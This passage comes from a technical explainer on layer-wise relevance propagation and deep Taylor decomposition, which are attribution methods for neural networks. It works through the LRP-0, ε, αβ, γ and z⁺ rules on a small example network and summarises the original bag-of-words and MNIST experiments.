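$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k\Big(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\Big).$$

The first hidden neuron of the example receives contributions of 2 and −1, which sum to 1. If it had a bias of 1, its total would be 2, and it would pass on half its relevance while the bias absorbed the rest. A bias of −0.5 would reduce the total to 0.5. The neuron would then pass on twice its relevance, so the bias would add relevance to the layers below.

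There are three ways to handle the relevance assigned to a neuron's bias. One is to accept the loss and treat the bias as an additional input that keeps its share. Another is to divide that share equally among the real inputs, as in the linear case, which Bach and colleagues allow "if necessary". The third is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs share all of the neuron's relevance. This last option changes the heatmap when a neuron is active mainly because of its bias, since the inputs then receive credit for an activation that would have occurred without them.

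### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 produces exactly the same heatmap as gradient × input. *Not Just a Black Box* pointed this out in 2016. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2018) included it in a more general account of how LRP modifies the gradient.

The proof works down from the output and shows that every neuron $k$ in every layer has the relevance

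$$R_k = a_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

At the output this is true because the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it is true for one layer. An active neuron in that layer has $a_k = z_k$, since the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Its message to neuron $j$ is therefore

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\; a_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\, w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

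An inactive neuron has no relevance and sends nothing, just as no gradient passes through it. Adding up the messages that arrive at neuron $j$ gives

$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j},$$

where the last step is the chain rule. The statement thus holds for the layer below as well, and so on down to the pixels, where it reads $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

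In the example both hidden neurons are active, so near the input the network computes

$$f = 4(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = 7x_1 - 3x_2.$$

The gradient is (7, −3), and multiplying it by the inputs (1, 2) gives (7, −6), as before.

The proof would also go through with biases, provided that $z_k$ includes them.

In the equations above, the $z_k$ in the denominator cancels with the $a_k$ that the relevance already contains, so dividing by a small $z_k$ produces very large messages only if the gradient is large. A weakly active ReLU neuron may send out many times its own relevance, but that relevance is correspondingly small. The instability that worried Bach and colleagues is therefore the familiar noisiness of gradients in these networks rather than a separate numerical problem.

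The equivalence also qualifies their claim that LRP differs from derivative-based methods and needs no second point. For this rule and this type of network, LRP gives a product that one can compute without propagating scores layer by layer. LRP-0 therefore has the same implicit reference point of zero as that product and also depends on how the input is encoded.

The claim holds better for other activation functions. Bach and colleagues also used hyperbolic tangent (tanh) neurons, whose output levels off at 1 for large inputs. For such a neuron the cancellation is incomplete, and the ratio $\tanh(z_k)/z_k$ takes the place of the derivative. At $z_k = 3$ the derivative is about 0.01 and the ratio about 0.33, so a saturated neuron blocks the gradient almost completely but still passes on relevance. In the digit experiments, the tanh and ReLU networks gave similar heatmaps, which Bach and colleagues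 attribute to LRP not using the gradient. The evidence for this similarity is visual inspection of a few digits, but the algebra makes it plausible.

More generally, the rule works for any neuron that applies a function to a sum of terms, one for each input. The function can have jumps or corners because the rule doesn't use its derivative. Some layers don't have this form, such as local renormalisation, which divides a neuron's activation by the activity of its neighbours. For these layers, Bach and colleagues instead use a Taylor approximation of each individual neuron.

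### LRP-ε and the relevance it loses

LRP-ε adds a small positive constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k,$$

with the sign of zero taken as positive. The denominator can never be smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the messages are bounded. Without a bias, a neuron passes on the fraction $|z_k|/(|z_k| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance, and the rest disappears.

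With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the output neuron of the example passes on 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the score. The hidden neurons receive 3.2 and −2.4, which add up to 0.8. The first hidden neuron has a total of 1 and also passes on 80 percent, while the second has a total of 3 and passes on 92 percent. The inputs receive about 4.38 and −4.04, which add up to 0.34. Almost two thirds of the score is lost, although no neuron loses more than a fifth of its relevance. This happens because the positive relevance goes through the neuron with the smaller total and shrinks more than the negative relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the inputs would receive 1.63 and −1.75, so the heatmap of a positive score would have a slightly negative total.

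The derivation in the previous part shows that, in a ReLU network, LRP-ε is gradient × input with an additional factor of $a_k/(a_k + \varepsilon)$ at each neuron. This factor is close to 1 for strongly active neurons and close to 0 for weakly active ones. The rule therefore suppresses contributions that pass through weakly active neurons, which removes much of the noise in the gradients but also some real effects. If $\varepsilon$ becomes very large, no relevance reaches the pixels.

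The effect of a given $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the activations. Montavon (2016) therefore scales it to each layer in *Tutorial*, a programming guide he updated in 2019 to accompany the overview. For his digit network, he uses a tenth of the root mean square of the layer's totals $z_k$. His code adds this quantity even when the total is negative. In hidden ReLU layers this makes no difference, because neurons with negative totals are inactive and have no relevance to pass on.

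For the digit heatmaps described above, Bach and colleagues left out the stabiliser. They had found that it lost relevance, especially when they explained a class other than the digit's own. Such heatmaps contain much evidence both for and against the class, so unequal losses can easily change the balance, as they do in the small network.

### The αβ-rule

The αβ-rule bounds the messages by dividing positive and negative contributions separately. Let $z_{jk}^+$ be the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let $z_{jk}^-$ be the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. In the form that Samek and colleagues give, the rule is

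$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\quad \beta \ge 0.$$

Positive contributions share $\alpha$ times the neuron's relevance, and negative contributions share $-\beta$ times that relevance. The rule sets $\alpha - \beta = 1$, which is meant to conserve relevance. Contributions within each group cannot cancel, so each group's denominator is close to zero only if all its contributions are tiny. The absolute values of a neuron's messages add up to at most $\alpha + \beta$ times its relevance.

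Samek and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ because these values gave sharp, attractive heatmaps for a wide range of networks and still showed contradicting evidence as negative relevance. This is a judgement about appearance and does not establish that these values describe the network better than others. In the small network, they give the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and −1. The first hidden neuron has contributions of both signs and sends 4 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The second received only positive contributions, so the rule doubles its relevance of −1 and has no negative contributions to offset this. It sends −0.67 to $x_1$ and −1.33 to $x_2$. The inputs therefore get 3.33 and −3.33, which sum to 0, although the score is 1.

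The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ therefore guarantees conservation only at neurons that have contributions of both signs. Almost every neuron in a layer with hundreds of inputs has both, but the weights in average pooling are all positive. With non-negative activations, every average-pooling layer would double the relevance under these settings, so such layers need a rule other than the αβ-rule.

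The original definition uses a different sign convention, which can mislead readers comparing papers. Bach and colleagues write a plus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the popular setting becomes $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. Their numerical example sets both parameters to one half. A negative contribution divided by a negative sum is positive, so this setting gives positive relevance to inputs that inhibited a neuron. In the small network, it gives 0.33 to $x_1$ and 0.42 to $x_2$, so $x_2$ appears to be the stronger evidence for the class even though removing it would raise the score to 7.

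The two definitions also treat biases differently. Bach and colleagues add the positive part of the bias to the positive denominator and the negative part to the negative one, so a bias still absorbs relevance. They say the rule does not leak relevance, but this is true only in comparison with LRP-ε. Samek and colleagues leave biases out of their definition.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, negative contributions receive nothing. If the activations are also non-negative, the rule becomes the z⁺-rule:

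$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k,$$

where $w^+$ stands for $\max(0, w)$. This rule has a derivation from root points at the individual neurons, and a method called Excitation Backprop uses the same formula. It conserves relevance at every active neuron without a bias, because a neuron with no positive contributions could not be active. All relevances stay non-negative if the score is positive.

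In the example, the output neuron passes all its relevance to the first hidden neuron, which passes it all to $x_1$. The result, (1, 0), satisfies both conservation and positivity, but it hides that $x_2$ lowers the score by 6. The z⁺-rule shows which inputs supported the neurons that supported the class, so a zero does not imply that the input made no difference.

### LRP-γ

LRP-γ favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. As Montavon implements the definition from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, it increases every positive weight by a factor of $1 + \gamma$, leaves negative weights as they are, and then divides relevance in proportion:

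$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{b_k + \gamma b_k^+ + \sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k.$$

Positive biases grow by the same factor. They stay in the denominator, so here too a bias keeps its share.

Setting $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive weights. The output neuron of the example now has contributions of 8 and −3, which add up to 5, so the hidden neurons receive 1.6 and −0.6. The contributions to the first hidden neuron become 4 and −1, which add up to 3, so it sends back 2.13 and −0.53. Both contributions to the second hidden neuron double, so their proportions stay the same and it sends back −0.2 and −0.4. The inputs receive about 1.93 and −0.93, which add up to 1.

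Increasing $\gamma$ moves the result continuously from LRP-0, at $\gamma = 0$, towards the z⁺-rule, because the negative weights become negligible next to the positive ones. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the inputs receive 5.05 and −4.05, and with $\gamma = 10$ they receive 1.10 and −0.10. LRP-γ is meant to keep positive and negative relevance from growing as they cancel from layer to layer, while still showing some negative evidence. Unlike the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$, it conserves relevance at neurons whose contributions are all positive, because it has one denominator for both signs.

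LRP-γ assumes non-negative activations. If $a_j$ is negative, a positive weight produces a negative contribution, and LRP-γ would magnify the negative contributions it is meant to reduce. ReLU outputs are never negative, but pixel values often are once the average colour has been subtracted. Montavon therefore stops one layer above the pixels and uses a special rule for the last step.

For the small network, the rules give the following relevances.

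| Rule | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 3.2 | −2.4 | 4.38 | −4.04 | 0.34 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3.33 | −3.33 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.93 | −0.93 | 1 |
| z⁺-rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In all five, the first input is evidence for the class, and in four the second is evidence against it. The amounts differ, by a factor of seven for the first input, and conservation cannot show which are right, since three quite different rows have the correct total. Samek and colleagues conclude that no single rule works equally well for every model and dataset. Users now commonly apply different rules to different layers of the same network, a practice that *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) evaluates.

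### One modified backward pass

A program never has to handle the messages one by one. Montavon breaks the step from one layer to the layer below into four operations on whole layers:

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k,\qquad s_k = \frac{R_k}{z_k},\qquad c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, s_k,\qquad R_j = a_j c_j.$$

The first operation repeats the forward computation. The second divides each neuron's relevance by its total, $z_k$. The third sends the results back along the weights, and the last multiplies by the activations. The program uses the modified weights and biases in the first and third operations for LRP-γ, and adds $\varepsilon$ to $z_k$ for LRP-ε. The αβ-rule takes two rounds, one for the positive contributions and one for the negative.

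For the lower layer of the small network with LRP-0, the totals are $z = (1, 3)$ and the relevances above are (4, −3), so $s = (4, -1)$. Sending these values back gives $c_1 = 2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 7$ and $c_2 = -0.5 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot (-1) = -3$. Multiplying by the inputs gives 7 and −6. The intermediate values 7 and −3 are the gradient, as expected from the equivalence.

The third operation can be computed as a gradient, because $c_j$ is the derivative of $\sum_k z_k s_k$ with respect to $a_j$ when the values $s_k$ are held fixed. Software for training networks computes such derivatives automatically, even for convolutions, where writing out the sums by hand would be laborious. The programmer only has to supply the modified layer and make sure the software treats $s_k$ as a constant. Max-pooling layers do not have the required form of a weighted sum, so Montavon replaces them with average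 pooling during the backward pass. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, includes an implementation of LRP that lets the user choose a rule for each layer.

The backward pass starts with the score of the class being explained at its output neuron and zeros at all the others. In Montavon's example, a standard image network called VGG-16 scores a photograph of a castle 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". To explain "castle", the program starts with 11.0 at that class's neuron and zero at the other 999. Explaining "church" requires a second backward pass. Both passes use the activations stored during the forward pass.

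LRP needs one forward pass to obtain the activations and one backward pass, plus the repeated forward computation within each layer, so it takes about as much computation as a gradient. Integrated gradients needs many gradient evaluations for one heatmap. LRP's advantage persists in much larger models. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends the method to transformers, reports a computational efficiency similar to that of a single backward pass. LRP's backward pass also gives the relevance of every hidden neuron without extra computation.

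### The original application to bag-of-words classifiers

The 2015 version of LRP covered kernel machines as well as neural networks, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer wise relevance propagation*, a summary by the research group behind the method. Kernel machines classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Bach and colleagues developed this part of LRP for bag-of-words classifiers, which were still popular for images at the time and which they considered better suited to small training sets.

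A bag-of-words classifier first computes a description of many small, overlapping regions of the image, for example of the edge directions in each. It compares these descriptions, called local features, with a fixed vocabulary of typical ones, the "visual words". Adding up the matches over the whole image produces a list $v$ with one number for each of the $D$ words, and the positions of the regions drop out. A support vector machine then scores this list by comparing it with the lists $t_i$ of selected training images:

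$$f(v) = b + \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, k(t_i, v).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if training image $i$ shows the object and −1 if it doesn't, $\lambda_i$ is a learned weight, and the kernel $k$ measures similarity. Layer-wise relevance propagation can treat these stages as layers and pass relevance back through them in three steps.

The first step divides the score among the visual words. Some kernels are themselves sums over words. The histogram intersection kernel, for instance, adds up the smaller of the two values for each word. In this case the division is exact:

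$$R_d = \frac{b}{D} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \min(t_{i,d},\, v_d).$$

Other kernels multiply or exponentiate across words and have no such form. For these kernels, Bach and colleagues use a Taylor expansion around a root point, so the shares add up to the score only approximately. So their claim that LRP doesn't need a second point applies to only some of the classifiers in their paper.

The second step passes each word's relevance to the local features that matched it, in proportion to the strength of the match. If $m_d(l)$ is the strength with which feature $l$ matches word $d$, then

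$$R_l = \sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l')}.$$

The proportional rule breaks down for words that match nothing in the image, because the denominator is zero. Such words can still carry relevance, since their absence may distinguish the image from training images that contain them. Bach and colleagues divide this relevance equally among all local features. If the classifier keeps only the strongest match for each word instead of adding up all the matches, the feature with that match receives all of the word's relevance.

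The third step divides the relevance of each local feature equally among the pixels of its region, and a pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the regions that cover it. This equal division conserves relevance but doesn't show which part of a region mattered, so the heatmap can't be finer than the regions.

Bach and colleagues first tested the procedure on artificial pictures of 102 by 102 pixels, using a classifier trained to detect whether a picture contained a polygon. The counterexamples contained only circles or nothing. For a larger picture containing both polygons and circles, they ran the procedure on overlapping tiles. Pixels near polygons received positive relevance, pixels near circles received weakly negative relevance, and empty areas stayed close to zero. The method located the polygons even though the training labels contained no positions. The classifier's matching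 step ranks words by distance and its output changes in jumps, so an ordinary gradient could not have passed through it.

They then explained classifiers for photographs from the 2009 edition of PASCAL VOC. The heatmaps for "person" emphasised faces and hands, while hair alone did not count. Blue sky appeared to help the aeroplane classifier, as other researchers had suspected, and the tails of the aeroplanes consistently received negative relevance. The cat classifier responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture. These observations come from a few selected pictures, with no independent record of what the classifiers relied on. They yield hypotheses that one can test, for instance by showing the cat classifier a picture of a plastered wall without a cat.

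## Deep Taylor decomposition: deriving the rules from root points

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as a set of constraints that many propagation rules can meet. The constraints give no reason to choose one of these rules over another, and Montavon and colleagues call the original choice mainly heuristic. Their deep Taylor decomposition, published as a preprint in 2015 and a journal article in 2017, derives rules from Taylor expansions. It replaces a single expansion of the whole network, which is rarely tractable, with a simple expansion at each neuron.

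A neuron is much easier to analyse than a network. A single ReLU neuron has only two linear regions, one where it is active and one where its output is zero, separated by a plane with a known equation. A formula can therefore give the root directly. The terms of each neuron's expansion become the messages that LRP sends to the layer below.

Montavon and colleagues describe this as divide and conquer. In a network that detects cats, the expansion at the top layer only needs to identify which neurons in that layer matter for "cat", without considering pixels. The expansion at the lowest layer only needs to divide each neuron's relevance among a few neighbouring pixels. If every local expansion is exact, total relevance is the same in every layer. If every local expansion also produces only non-negative terms, no pixel receives negative relevance.

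### One layer of neurons and a sum

The simplest network for the derivation has one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that adds them up:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),\qquad f = \sum_j a_j,\qquad b_j \le 0.$$

Requiring the biases to be non-positive ensures that roots exist, because an all-zero input then gives an output of zero. But a neuron with weights (1, 1) and a bias of 1 outputs at least 1 for every non-negative input, so it has no root among those inputs.

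The first expansion is at the output. Its relevance is the score, $f = \sum_j a_j$, and a root is a set of activations that add up to zero. Since ReLU neurons cannot have negative outputs, the only possible root is the one where all activations are zero. The slope with respect to each activation is 1, so the expansion gives

$$R_j = 1\cdot(a_j - 0) = a_j.$$

Each hidden neuron receives its own activation as relevance. This makes the next expansion possible, because the relevance is now a known function of the inputs:

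$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

Each hidden neuron has its own expansion and root $\tilde x^{(j)}$. An inactive neuron has no relevance to redistribute. For an active neuron, the function is linear from the input to the boundary where the neuron switches off, so an expansion around a point on this boundary has no error.

The boundary is also where the ReLU has its corner, so its slope there is undefined. Sixt and Landgraf make explicit that the derivation uses the slope from the active side, which is the weight $w_{ij}$. This choice avoids the empty heatmaps that smooth non-negative functions produce.

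### How a search direction determines the rule

The boundary of a neuron contains infinitely many roots. Montavon and colleagues choose one by starting at the input and moving in a straight line until the neuron's output reaches zero. Let $v$ be the direction of the line, so that the root is $\tilde x = x - t\,v$ for some number $t$. Setting the neuron's total to zero at this point gives

$$t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_{i} v_{i}\, w_{ij}}.$$

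The term of the expansion that belongs to input $i$ is its weight times the distance it moved, $w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde x_i) = w_{ij}\,t\,v_i$. The message is therefore

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}\, w_{i'j}}\;R_j.$$

This is a propagation rule, and each choice of $v$ produces a different one. The message equals the input's current contribution to the neuron, $w_{ij}x_i$, minus its contribution at the root, $w_{ij}\tilde x_i$.

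*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which builds on this framework, names the root point and the way the bias is divided among the inputs as two core design choices. For a single ReLU neuron, choosing the root point also determines how the bias is divided. The contributions at the root add up to $-b_j$, so subtracting them distributes the bias among the inputs. The bias therefore disappears from the denominator, and the inputs receive all of the neuron's relevance.

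What remains is the choice of direction. Montavon and colleagues base it on the values that the inputs can take.

**Unrestricted inputs.** If any real number is allowed, they take the nearest root. The shortest way to a plane is perpendicular to it, which for this boundary means along the weights, so $v_i = w_{ij}$. The result is the w²-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j.$$

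The fractions do not depend on the input values, so each neuron always divides its relevance in the same proportions. The heatmap differs between images only because the relevances $R_j$ differ.

**Non-negative inputs.** The nearest root can contain negative values, which a ReLU layer cannot output. Finding the nearest root within the permitted range can be difficult, so Montavon and colleagues search only one line segment that is certain to stay inside it. At the far end of this segment, all inputs with positive weights are zero and all others keep their values. No input excites the neuron there, so its output is zero. The search direction is $v_i = x_i$ for positive weights and $v_i = 0$ for negative ones. Substituting this direction into the general message gives the z⁺-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}^+$. The rule assigns nothing to inhibiting inputs because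 they have the same value at the root as in the actual input.

**Inputs with bounds.** Pixel values normally lie between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, with $l_i \le 0 \le h_i$. Here the far end of the segment is the worst possible image for the neuron. Each pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and each pixel with a negative weight its highest. Moving towards that image gives the zᴮ-rule, where the B stands for the box of permitted values:

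$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} u_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad u_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}^-|,$$

with $w^- = \min(0, w)$. Neither part of $u_{ij}$ can be negative. A pixel earns relevance by being brighter than its minimum where the neuron responds to brightness, or darker than its maximum where brightness would inhibit the neuron.

The rule also helps with the encoding problem. Apart from the weights, $u_{ij}$ contains only distances from the bounds, so adding a constant to every pixel value doesn't change the messages if the biases are corrected and the bounds move by the same amount.

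### One neuron with four roots

The first hidden neuron of the small network in the previous section has weights (2, −0.5), input (1, 2) and no bias, so its activation is 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1. For the zᴮ-rule, let both inputs have the bounds 0 and 3. The direction is then (1 − 0, 2 − 3) = (1, −1), and the denominator is 2 · 1 + (−0.5) · (−1) = 2.5. The root is (1 − 0.4, 2 + 0.4) = (0.6, 2.4), and the relevances are 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 and −0.5 · (−0.4) = 0.2.

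| Rule | Permitted inputs | Root | Distance from the input | Relevance of input 1 | Relevance of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²-rule | any real numbers | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| z⁺-rule | non-negative | (0.5, 2) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| zᴮ-rule | between 0 and 3 | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LRP-0 | any of these | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |

Montavon and colleagues derive LRP-0 in the same way, by searching the segment between the input and the origin, so that $v_i = x_i$. All inputs shrink together, including the inhibiting one, so input 2 receives negative relevance for inhibiting the neuron. The root is the origin only because this neuron has no bias. With a bias of −0.5, the root would be halfway to the origin, at (0.5, 1). Sixt and Landgraf also list a search direction for the later LRP-γ, which shrinks exciting inputs faster than inhibiting ones by a factor of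 $1 + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the root here is (0.33, 1.33) and the relevances are 1.33 and −0.33, between those of LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule.

Input 2 inhibits the neuron, but the zᴮ-rule gives it a positive relevance of 0.2 because its value is 2 when it could have been 3, so it inhibits the neuron less than it could have. The w²-rule also gives it positive relevance, because input 2 is slightly larger at the nearest root. Whether an input's relevance is positive, negative or zero therefore depends on the root.

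The range of permitted values rules out some roots but leaves more than one. For example, the point (0.75, 3) is also a root of this neuron and lies within both bounds, and it gives each input half of the relevance. The derivation therefore still requires choosing a segment, and Sixt and Landgraf see no principled way to do so.

Adding a second neuron, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) = 3$, shows how the messages combine and raises the score to 1 + 3 = 4. The z⁺-rule divides the 3 into 1 and 2, which brings the total for each input to 2. The totals are 2.44 and 1.56 under the w²-rule, 1.8 and 2.2 under the zᴮ-rule, and 3 and 1 under LRP-0. Under the z⁺-rule, the first neuron has its root at (0.5, 2) and the second at (0, 0). A heatmap from deep Taylor decomposition therefore combines comparisons with several reference points, one for each active neuron, rather than comparing the image with a single reference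 image.

### The consistency propositions

Montavon and colleagues prove that their three rules are consistent, meaning conservative and positive, for every network of the one-layer form above. The propositions, one per rule, cover the w²-rule with any real inputs, the z⁺-rule with non-negative inputs, and the zᴮ-rule with inputs inside their bounds.

All three proofs use the fact that the fractions in each rule are non-negative and add up to 1 for each neuron. Each neuron therefore passes on all of its own relevance, which is $a_j$, and the activations add up to $f$. The only exception to handle is a denominator of zero. In the z⁺-rule, this means that no input excites the neuron. Since its bias is not positive either, the neuron must be inactive and has no relevance to pass on. Similar arguments work for the other two rules. No such proposition holds for LRP-0, because it is conservative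 but not positive, as the −1 in the table shows.

The propositions show that the rules meet the definitions, but they don't give a reason to choose one rule over another. Spreading the score evenly over the image is also consistent. The case for preferring one of the three rules depends on whether its root is a sensible point of comparison.

### Relevance models for deeper networks

The derivation above relied on knowing how a neuron's relevance depends on its inputs. In the one-layer network, a hidden neuron's relevance was its activation. In a deeper network, it also depends on what the layers above compute. A neuron that detects whiskers should receive relevance for "cat" only if the higher layers used its output, and its own inputs do not contain this information.

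Montavon and colleagues handle this with a relevance model, a function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations in a lower layer and can be decomposed. They propose two such models, both designed to resemble the one-layer network so that the rules already derived apply.

The first is the min-max model, which has to be trained. For a neuron $k$ it predicts

$$\hat R_k = \sum_j y_j,\qquad y_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + g_j\Big),\qquad g_j = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big).$$

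Here $v_{ij}$, $v_{lj}$ and $d_j$ are new parameters, and $R_l$ are relevances from the layer above. The term $g_j$ acts as a bias that is never positive, as the one-layer derivation requires. It keeps unit $j$ off when nothing in the upper layer matches the feature the unit responds to. Training minimises the average squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and the true relevance $R_k$. The decomposition then distributes the predicted relevance instead of the true one, so it conserves relevance only as accurately as the model predicts it.

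Training such a model for every neuron of a large network would take far too much work, so Montavon and colleagues add a training-free model. It assumes that the layer above has already been through the z⁺-rule. A neuron's relevance then contains its own activation as a factor:

$$R_k = a_k \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+\,R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+} = a_k\, c_k.$$

If $c_k$ were a constant, the relevance would be the output of an ordinary ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by $c_k$. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues call this a relevance neuron. Its root is the same as before, because multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its zeros. The constant also cancels between the numerator and denominator of the message, so a program never has to calculate it. Applying the z⁺-rule gives each neuron in the next layer down a relevance that is again its activation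 times a positive factor, so the same argument can be repeated layer by layer down to the pixels, which is why the method is called "deep" Taylor decomposition.

However, $c_k$ is not constant, since the activation $a_k$ appears in its denominators. Montavon and colleagues argue that the effect is small because each denominator sums many activations. If 100 neurons contribute equally to such a sum, raising one contribution by 10 percent changes the sum by 0.1 percent. With two neurons, the change would be 5 percent, so the argument holds only for wide layers. Montavon and colleagues also treat the relevances $R_l$ as fixed, although they depend on the activations below. Sixt and Landgraf dispute both the treatment of $c_k$ as constant and the roots that follow from it.

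The training-free model holds only if the layer above uses the z⁺-rule, so every layer except the lowest has to use that rule. Only the step to the pixels can use the w²-rule or the zᴮ-rule instead. The derivation therefore does not cover the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, but the tutorial still recommends it for users who need negative relevance or find the heatmaps too diffuse. The tutorial also recommends training networks to suit the theory, with zero or negative biases and with sum or average pooling instead of max-pooling.

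*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies the technique outside neural networks, to classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. The method has to distribute a product of three terms that all depend on the input. It treats two of them as locally constant, uses a linear function for the third, and places its reference points on line segments, with an adjustable parameter for the position. The paper reports that the approximation is especially accurate when one pair of stored examples dominates the decision.

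### Pooling and continuity

The article's version of the training-free model also includes pooling. It treats the ratio of a pool's output to the sum of its activations as another constant. This ratio stays the same if all activations in the pool grow by the same factor or if neurons swap activations, and in a large pool, independent changes to individual neurons are roughly equivalent to such swaps. The resulting rule divides relevance among a pool's neurons in proportion to their activations, even for max-pooling.

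Bach and colleagues had instead given all the relevance to the most active neuron of a max-pooling layer. If two neurons have activations of 3.0 and 2.9, this winner-take-all rule assigns all the relevance to the first, and a tiny change to the image can move it all to the second. The proportional rule assigns them 51 and 49 percent, and a small change to the image barely alters these shares.

Montavon and colleagues regard such continuity as a requirement for good explanations. They illustrate it with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs, which they build from three hidden ReLU neurons and an output neuron that halves their sum:

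$$a_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2),\quad a_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),\quad a_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2),\quad f = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3}{2}\Big).$$

Gradient × input gives the relevances 2.01 and 0 at (2.01, 2), but 0 and 2.01 at (2, 2.01). The z⁺-rule gives 1.01 and 1 at the first point and 1 and 1.01 at the second, so its relevances don't jump. The same contrast appeared when a handwritten "2" was moved across the input of a convolutional network. The score changed relatively little, but the relevances from sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition varied strongly. Only those from deep Taylor decomposition were reasonably continuous.

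The relevances are continuous, but their values depend on how the network computes the function. For non-negative inputs, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2)$ also computes the larger input. At (3, 2), the z⁺-rule gives relevances of 2 and 1 for the first network and 1 and 2 for the second, although both networks output 3 there and agree on all other non-negative inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP and DeepLIFT for this dependence on implementation.

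### Experiments on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a task where the location of the evidence is known. Each 28-by-56-pixel image shows two MNIST digits side by side. The network must output 100 if one of the digits is a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. In the positive examples, the other digit is a distractor between 4 and 9. Because their target is always 100, all positive examples should have about the same amount of relevance to distribute. Pixel values range from −0.5 (black) to 1.5 (white), and the zᴮ-rule uses these limits as its bounds. Training kept all biases at or below zero.

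The first network has one layer of 400 ReLU neurons and a sum, as in the derivation. All the methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also placed a considerable amount on the blank border of the image. Simple Taylor decomposition was selective but left out parts of the digit. The w²-rule produced blurred heatmaps that did not quite line up with the strokes, plausibly because the rule ignores the pixel values when dividing a neuron's relevance. The zᴮ-rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they were complete and well aligned.

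The second network has two such layers. The first combines 400 neurons into 100 by adding them in groups of four, and the second adds up another 400 to produce the score. Montavon and colleagues applied the z⁺-rule in the upper layer and the zᴮ-rule in the lower one. They checked conservation by plotting the scores of many examples against the sums of their pixel relevances, and they checked positivity by counting how often each relevance value occurred.

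| Method, two-layer network | Relevances add up to the score | All relevances non-negative | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | no | yes | uneven, partly on the border or the distractor |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | no, much is lost | yes | clean background, some relevance on the distractor |
| Deep Taylor, min-max model | nearly | yes | balanced, less affected by the distractor |
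| Deep Taylor, training-free model | yes | yes | similar to the min-max model |

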